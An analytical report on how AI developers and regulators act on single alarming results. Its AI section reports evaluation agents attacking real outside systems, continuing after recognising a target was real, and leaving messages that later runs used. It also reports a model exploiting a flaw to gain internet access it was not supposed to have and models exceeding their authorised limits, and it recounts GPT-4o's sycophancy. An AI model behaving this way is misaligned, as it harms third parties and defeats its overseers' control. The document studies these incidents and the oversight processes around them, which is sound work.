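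The January incident fits the original diagnosis best. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times. The model's behaviour was still poor, because it never checked whether it had permission to enter the outside system, but a working command would probably have prevented the break-in.

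The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as one problem in the supply of evaluations, since the same partner built all the environments. It mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and cites The Next Web's summer report of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". When developers buy tests from the same company and one of them finds a fault, the others have good reason to search their records. But an open connection explains only how the models reached the internet, not why Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

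### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

One case helps separate the two explanations because the internet access was deliberate. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute allowed access so that agents could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and discovered the attack that Anthropic later replayed, which targeted an open-source GitHub project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also stopped related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

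After the incident was contained, AISI spent days reconstructing what had happened. It reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The alert had led staff to one of the 10 runs, and the review found the other nine. The activity had started on 25 July, three days before the alert. A maintainer of the open-source project had rejected the malicious change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

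This search was far easier than Anthropic's because AISI knew exactly which runs belonged to the exercise, and there were few enough for people to examine closely. The behaviour was also much more common. Reading ten of the 122 transcripts at random would have had about a 59% chance of including at least one of the bad runs. In Anthropic's first search, only about one in 23,500 runs was part of an incident.

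Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not 19 separate failures. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. If one run can make misbehaviour easier in the next, the count of 10 in 122 is a poor estimate of how often misbehaviour would happen again.

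AISI found faults in its own test as well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI's case supports Anthropic's later diagnosis better than its first, at least for Mythos 5, because nobody had opened the connection by accident and some of the tasks were sound.

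AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, because no monitor was dedicated to the evaluation itself. Both AISI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors meant to catch such behaviour during a run. AISI also announced an audit of its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### METR's review

Nearly everything known about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic, which chose the records, ran the scans and trained the model that reviewed them. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate independently. METR would get transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees would be free to share confidential information with it. The agreement had an initial term of eight weeks, which the two could extend. AISI also intended to have METR review AISI's own incident.

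METR had apparently not published its findings on the hacking incidents by early November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes METR's 5 November report on how AI is accelerating Anthropic's research as separate from METR's investigation of the incidents.

Reviewers who see only a company's report can't find a transcript that the company forgot to search. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that METR researchers have since received employee-level access to Anthropic's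 internal systems, which could let them check the choice of records for themselves.

METR, which also runs evaluations, reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed account (METR, 2026).

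## Developers' written triggers and the warnings they passed over

Anthropic began searching its records in July 2026 because another company had disclosed an incident. Its published safety policy did not require the search. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a policy for testing whether their most advanced models can cause very severe harm and for responding to worrying results. These policies give evaluators much less guidance for cases where a model has the expected abilities but does something strange.

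### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm without precautions, such as greatly helping someone carry out a damaging cyberattack. The company tests a new model against these levels before its first external release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

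Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, because a company that waited for a model to reach a critical level would have no time to prepare. A model that reaches an alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results, expert judgment or other information, so one test result could in principle be enough to trigger an alert. But the framework contains no scores, so an outsider can't tell what result would count.

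When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level, bring in experts as needed and write a response plan. Most plans involve stronger safeguards. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the threshold was too cautious, but a company under commercial pressure could easily change it just to stop the alerts.

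The framework leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a person or committee. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

In 2025, under an earlier version of the framework, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level itself, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Google still released the model, but it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards because it thought a revised model might reach the critical level in the next few months.

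### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" level, at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, and a "Critical" level, at which it must have them even during development.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers and decides in advance which scores, called indicative thresholds, would suggest that a model has reached one of these levels. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, along with any observations that affect how to read them. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached the level, or ask for a "deep dive", which might include attempts by human experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies or tests by outsiders.

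One high score can therefore lead to deeper testing, but it does not settle the question, because the group considers all the evidence. If no automated test crosses its threshold, however, the group may settle it by recommending no further action. A misleadingly low score is the riskier error, since OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

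OpenAI followed roughly this sequence with its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several evaluations over a few days and the opinions of experts. Those first worrying results were enough for a public warning, but OpenAI ran more evaluations before formally confirming the Critical level 25 days later, on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

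For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done when it wrote the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way and that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

### Anthropic's case-by-case judgment

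Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, in the first version of its policy, the company committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, arguing that they might miss new risks or be too cautious. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

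The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still describes dangerous abilities but does not attach test scores to them. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how they behave and how well its safeguards work, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For models it uses only internally, it must publish this analysis within 30 days of determining that a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Because the 30 days start at that determination, the deadline does not limit how long staff can take to interpret a strange result.

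Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

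Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in only two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own safety measures are weaker than theirs. It can still choose to pause at other times.

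There is a good argument for this flexibility, since a test that was hard two years ago may be easy for every current model. But flexible rules depend on judgments that are getting harder to make. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such conclusions required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

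| Developer | What leads to a closer look | Who decides | Is one result enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold | A "governance function" that the framework does not name | Possibly, to start an assessment |
| OpenAI | A high score on an automated test, or a request from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice | It can prompt a deep dive, but the final decision considers all the evidence |
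| Anthropic | Staff judge that a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy has no rule on this |

### Behaviour without a threshold

None of these policies would require the company in the running example to investigate the disclosed address. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers have other procedures for smaller harms.

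A bigger problem is that the policies can overlook strange behaviour that might be an early sign of something severe. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for release if it has not reached any of the framework's capability levels, reasoning that it lacks the abilities needed for serious harm. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for models that can understand their own situation and get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the risk that the model will act against its developers' wishes, and can take past incidents into account. A strange result therefore matters most after tests show that the model has reached a capability level.

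OpenAI's framework similarly sets stricter requirements for a model found to tend to undermine its safeguards, if the model has also reached High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI also promises to check any reasonable evidence that safeguards are not working as expected, which is the closest the framework comes to a general rule. In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion framework for legal requirements in California and the European Union, which also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

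Anthropic's policy is the broadest, because it requires each Risk Report to include evidence about behaviour as well as ability. But an incident just after one report might not be covered until the next, months later, unless staff decide that it changes the risk enough for a separate analysis.

Developers have some good reasons to put abilities first. A model that cannot break into a network will not do so, however badly it behaves. Ability also suits a written trigger because one valid success proves it, whereas nobody can write a specific test for unimagined behaviour. OpenAI has acknowledged that its fixed tests cover only known problems, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report.

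A developer can write a procedure for unexpected results without predicting them, as drug manufacturers do. The procedure could require a named person to read the transcript of any severe or unfamiliar behaviour within a day and record why the company did or did not look further.

### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI described how the update got through its checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

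Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy.

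OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these impressions. It decided that the positive results outweighed them, and later called this the wrong decision.

The positive results were much weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so a sycophantic model could pass every automated test. People often enjoy flattery, so a model might also do well in the A/B test because it was sycophantic. In the decision rule, a result that is just as likely with a defect as without one does not change P, the probability of a defect. The testers' vague unease was therefore the only evidence relevant to the problem.

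The way OpenAI had trained the update made the A/B result even less informative. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It then treated users' approval as evidence that the model was sound, even though it had trained the model partly to win that approval.

A small check would probably have found the problem. OpenAI could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, written a few dozen similar prompts and compared the old and new versions' answers. The update reached all users on 25 April, and within two days OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

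OpenAI then changed its release process, promising to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. The Preparedness Framework, which does not track sycophancy, had played no part in the decision, although OpenAI had published the current version only ten days before the update reached everyone.

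### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In Anthropic's case, the warnings came from customers. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic explained the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the software skip the most probable next token.

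Anthropic found customers' early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints had persisted and become more frequent. It fixed the routing fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

The first fault would have been hard to detect with ordinary tests. If Anthropic had run a 500-question benchmark on the affected service, about four questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if Claude had got all four wrong because of this, its score would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points. If Claude normally got 80% right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone would be about 1.8 points. Anthropic's actual tests also missed the damage users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

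The fault affected some customers much more than others, because once the system had sent someone to the wrong kind of server, it tended to send their later requests there too. One customer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Here too the failures were clustered, so an average across all requests hid a fault that was obvious to the people it affected. Their complaints seemed to contradict everyone else's experience.

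The complaints were harder to interpret because the three faults overlapped, and each had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms. No single cause explained all the reports. Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit when engineers can read customers' conversations, also made it harder to examine examples. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

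Anthropic had an earlier warning of one of the faults. In December 2024, it noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers believed they had fixed the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in the software that prepares the model's code for Google's chips. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Because the workaround had stopped the known failure without revealing its cause, engineers had no good way to tell whether removing it was safe.

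Anthropic responded by developing tests that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and by running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also began building tools to investigate complaints faster without weakening privacy protections. Continuous tests would have helped most at the end of August. If 16% of the 500 benchmark questions had gone to the wrong servers and a quarter of their answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have dropped by 4 points. An engineer could notice a drop that large, especially if it began on the day of a known change.

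### Decisions to stop in 2026

OpenAI acted more forcefully on several occasions in 2026. In one, after several incidents, it paused internal use of a long-horizon model, which can work on a task for a long time without human direction. It then built a monitoring system and tested it by replaying the model's past misbehaviour. An internal pause is easier to justify than a cancelled release, because customers don't lose a product and OpenAI could restore access once the new safeguards were ready. These were also reasons to pause after the first serious incident.

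OpenAI needed less evidence to stop work in September. On the 20th, a model in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, this one incident led OpenAI to halt training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. An Associated Press report instead connected the halt to summer episodes in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both may have mattered. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI already had strong reasons to suspect a wider problem, so one more escape could justify a much larger response than it would have a year earlier.

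In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It is unclear how many failed runs led to the decision, but reliability is a matter of rates, so the finding presumably rested on many runs.

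The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for how often a model may exceed its authority. But the previous Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and at that level OpenAI needs evidence that its safeguards would also work against a model that misbehaves. The framework suggests several kinds of evidence, including that the model consistently follows its instructions. That evidence is weaker if the model often ignores its limits, so once a model's abilities are dangerous enough, its behaviour can block a release. OpenAI had similar doubts about GPT-4o's behaviour, but it had much weaker evidence for them and no established rule that made behaviour a reason to wait.

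OpenAI has since begun to write down more of what it does after an incident. In September 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety problems. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its early guidelines include a section on investigating incidents in which a model misbehaves. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also trained its frontier models without live internet access. IT之家 reports that staff can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That makes a brief stop after one alarming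 result much more practical, although an 11-day halt is still expensive.

These changes do not show how many earlier warnings OpenAI passed over. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim, and the total does not show how many of the incidents OpenAI knew about before it acted. Outsiders may soon be better able to judge, because OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged and of how staff intervened.

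## How regulators act on a single failure

A developer that finds a strange result can usually decide how far to investigate, but a regulator can require a company to investigate further and hand over what it finds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, required this of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, in 2025 after one incident in which nobody was hurt.

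### One bus in Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus that was letting children off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out, signals that other traffic must wait. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children, and away down the other side. A local television station broadcast a video of it.

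On 17 October, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the usual first stage of a formal investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency had one reported incident and no crashes, but the investigation covered an estimated 2,000 vehicles. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week. From those figures and its discussions with Waymo, NHTSA concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

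The reasoning is sound, although NHTSA did not publish a calculation. If a Waymo car had passed a stopped bus only once in more than 100 million miles, catching it on camera would be a remarkable coincidence. The cars also ran the same software, so a mistake by one was evidence about them all. An opening inquiry takes little effort and hitting a child does great harm, so the decision rule would favour an inquiry even if a defect were fairly unlikely.

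Mileage is only a rough guide to how often the failure might happen, because a car can drive many miles without meeting a school bus. The number of stopped buses the cars had met would have been more useful, and NHTSA later asked for it.

In ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, a Waymo spokesperson said that the flashing lights and stop sign in the Atlanta incident were not visible from the car's angle, and that the car had kept a safe distance from the children. The company had already made improvements and planned more. If that explanation were complete, the fault would be limited to cars that approach a bus from the side.

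### Nineteen cases in Austin

The school district in Austin, Texas, had much better evidence, because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

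Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates meant to solve the problem. The district concluded that the updates were not working. That was a reasonable fear, but Waymo did not finish installing the updates until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had them yet. An investigator needs to know which version each car was running at the time to tell whether the repair failed or was still incomplete.

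The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Four days later, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, whether it had an appropriate fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said that Waymo refused to stop, and that by 1 December the company had received its 20th citation of the school year (CBS News, 2025, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

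### What NHTSA asked for

On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows how far an inquiry can spread from one incident:

- **Similar incidents.** Waymo had to list complaints, citations, lawsuits and internal reports from the previous three years. NHTSA included any case of passing a bus with its stop arm out, and cases of passing a bus that was only preparing to load.
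- **Exposure.** For every vehicle, Waymo had to state how many times it had encountered a stopped school bus.
- **Versions.** Each incident needed the exact software and hardware version. Waymo also had to describe every relevant design change since March 2020, and any planned for the next 120 days.
- **Records.** NHTSA wanted video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, with an explanation of the software's decisions.
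- **Human help.** Waymo had to explain when its remote staff, who advise a car that is unsure what to do, could let it pass a stopped bus.
- **Earlier analysis.** The company had to hand over its own tests and studies of the problem, including drafts.

An AI evaluator could use almost the same list. The count of encounters is easy to overlook, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) has the nearest public figure, quoting Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country.

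If "thousands" meant 3,000 and the fleet committed three violations a week, the failure rate would be 0.1%. At that rate, 100 staged encounters with a bus would probably show no failures.

NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) gives 20 January 2026 as the deadline for Waymo's answers. A company that does not answer promptly and fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Few outside evaluators of AI systems have a comparable way to get records that a developer would rather withhold.

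### The recall

Waymo had found a cause before those questions arrived, and described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted on 10 December. Waymo's software includes a feature that moves a car out of the way of "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. A software release in August changed how the system predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way.

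The feature had been in the software earlier without causing this problem, which appeared only when Waymo changed the predictions. Testing either part alone might therefore have missed the problem.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing an increase in how often cars passed school buses with extended stop arms. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. A second committee decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported that all of them had the defect, and all had received the new software before it filed the recall.

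The comparison with human drivers is relevant to how dangerous the cars are overall. Austin has recorded thousands of violations in the school year, and School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that people were driving in the vast majority. But there are far more human drivers, so the totals alone don't show who is more likely to illegally pass a given bus. Human drivers also make mistakes for many separate reasons, whereas Waymo's cars shared one fault, which the company could remove from all of them within two weeks.

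The recall was useful even though the cars already had the fix, because it required Waymo to describe a specific fault and remedy, with dates. NHTSA could then check later incidents against that account.

### Whether the fix worked

Incidents continued, and Blad reports that the Austin district had documented 23 by the time another federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements but, unlike NHTSA, cannot enforce vehicle-safety law.

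There were four more violations in the nine weeks after the district's letter, which suggests that the problem had lessened but not ended. If school holidays took up three of those weeks and the rate had stayed at 1.5 a week, the district could have expected about nine violations in the other six. Four or fewer would then happen by chance about 5% of the time.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) adds that the agency will look for the causes of those later incidents.

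Even if most incidents came after the fix, the fix may have lowered their rate, because the periods before and after it may be very different in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA opened the recall query almost a year after that. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those nine weeks and 11 in the 50 weeks that followed. The weekly rate would have fallen by about 80%. But if all 11 happened by the end of March, the rate up to then would have fallen by only about half.

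Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. Without the counts, dates and numbers of encounters, outsiders can't tell whether the fix mostly worked.

Waymo told Reuters that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is some evidence of progress, at least in places where buses have cameras. But schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. Waymo's own monitoring found the earliest incident it linked to the recalled fault, and that incident did not result in a citation.

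### Similar failures with different causes

A repair can also fully fix one cause of a failure while other causes keep producing failures that look the same. The school bus incidents probably had several causes.

| Incidents | Possible cause | A repair that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Lights and stop sign hidden from the car's angle, according to Waymo | Better recognition of buses from the side |
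| Violations that Waymo linked to the August release | Software that moved the car to avoid blocking the bus | The November update |
| Atlanta cases from before that release | Not the fault described in the recall | Depends on the cause |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker told the car that the bus had no active signals | Better views and training for remote staff, or a stricter rule for the car |

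The third row is based on the dates. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in the city's schools since May, but Waymo says the recalled fault appeared only with the August release. Any failure in May must therefore have had a different cause.

The first two rows may involve the same event. Waymo traces the recalled fault to an event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the bus had withdrawn its stop arm. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but Waymo did not say where its event took place. If they are the same event, a blocked view explains at most part of what the car did.

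The fourth row shows why a label such as "human error" can end an inquiry too soon. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident from video. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

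The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency is still working out the probable cause. School Bus Fleet overstated the account when it reported in a headline that the NTSB had determined human error was to blame.

The worker's answer was plainly wrong, but other factors may have contributed to the failure. The car had stopped correctly, but it still needed the worker to determine whether the signals were active. Other drivers were passing the bus, which may have influenced the software, the worker or neither. The worker may also have had a poor view. And Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer from a worker hundreds of miles away could send a car past a bus loading children, which retraining the worker would not change.

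NHTSA had asked about the role of remote staff on 3 December, almost six weeks before this incident. If it had asked only about the software fault that Waymo had already identified, it would have missed a second way the same failure could happen. An AI company that finds and repairs one cause of a disclosed address could likewise miss a second cause if it assumes that the repair rules out further disclosures, or that any further disclosure means the repair has failed.

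### A collision and a flooded road

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child running across a street near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and sent a formal report on 28 January, as an NHTSA order on automated vehicle crashes requires. The agency opened an investigation that day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) again starts from a single incident and covers the whole fleet, an estimated 3,067 vehicles.

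NHTSA took five days to open this case, compared with 25 after the Atlanta incident. This time, there was a minor injury, and the agency had a report directly from the company. In the Atlanta case, the agency relied on the likelihood that the same thing had happened before. In its summary of this case, it instead asks whether the car drove cautiously enough, given the time of day and the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

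That question is harder to settle, because the car may have done what its designers intended. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph when the child came out from between two vehicles. Waymo said the car braked to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

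If the model is right, the car reacted faster than a person would have. But the comparison assumes a human driver in the same situation, possibly travelling at the same speed, and a cautious person might have slowed down on seeing a crowd of children outside a school. NHTSA is therefore examining both how this car braked and how the cars should behave in school zones, including at drop-off time. The agency's request to Waymo again covers three years of complaints and incidents.

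Companies can also act on one failure without waiting for a regulator's findings. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 after one of them failed to stop fully on a flooded high-speed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a general fault, in which a car on a faster road may detect water too deep to cross and slow down without stopping. Waymo concluded from the one incident that other cars would do the same, and its recall covered two generations of the driving system.

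### How NHTSA chooses its cases

These examples are unusual, because NHTSA investigates very few strange events. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 needed further review. The agency opened only 88 formal investigations that year. Many problems never reached that stage, because manufacturers agreed to a recall during earlier discussions.

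NHTSA staff review complaints, manufacturers' reports, news stories and information from local governments to decide what to investigate. They can shorten the process when a risk is severe or changing quickly. According to older NHTSA training slides, staff compare a vehicle model's complaint rate with that of similar vehicles, look for differences in design, and check for earlier recalls and for action in other countries. Waymo's driverless taxis have few close equivalents, so they are harder to compare this way.

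NHTSA can act before anyone is injured. In its guidance on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) treated a vulnerability in automated safety technology as a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk, and claimed authority over "emerging or contingent" risks. It followed this approach in an earlier investigation of Waymo. NHTSA knew of no alleged injuries, but it was concerned that cars had hit clearly visible objects that a competent driver would have avoided, and that some had driven into oncoming lanes.

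A preliminary evaluation can end in a recall, a closed case or a more thorough investigation. The slides give a target of four months, but the school bus evaluation lasted almost 13, even though it had already led to a recall in its second month. It's hard to say how much of that time was useful, but an evaluation that opens quickly can still take a long time to finish.

NHTSA received data on a faulty General Motors ignition switch as early as 2003, according to an audit by the US transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2015), but GM did not begin recalling the cars until 2014. Some of the reports described the switch problem specifically, but others lacked detail or were categorized inconsistently, which made the pattern harder to see when the agency was deciding whether to investigate.

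According to the National Law Review, the auditors also found that NHTSA did not consistently work out what its data would look like without a defect, so it could not separate random variation from a real change. An AI evaluator who doesn't know how often a healthy model fails a test has the same problem.

A later audit, by DOT OIG (2023), credited NHTSA with better data systems and procedures, but found that it had missed its time targets for all five types of investigation examined and did not consistently document the information it used. One of the recommendations listed by Automotive Fleet is that NHTSA's review panels record their reasons for deciding not to investigate. Someone who sees a second odd report a year later can then find out why a colleague dismissed the first.

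### What AI law treats as an incident

A television station showed video of Waymo's failure in Atlanta, and school bus cameras recorded its failures in Austin. By contrast, few people outside an AI company can see its test results, so AI laws depend heavily on developers to report incidents themselves. How each law defines an incident therefore matters a lot.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An alarming test result that causes none of these harms does not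 meet the definition.

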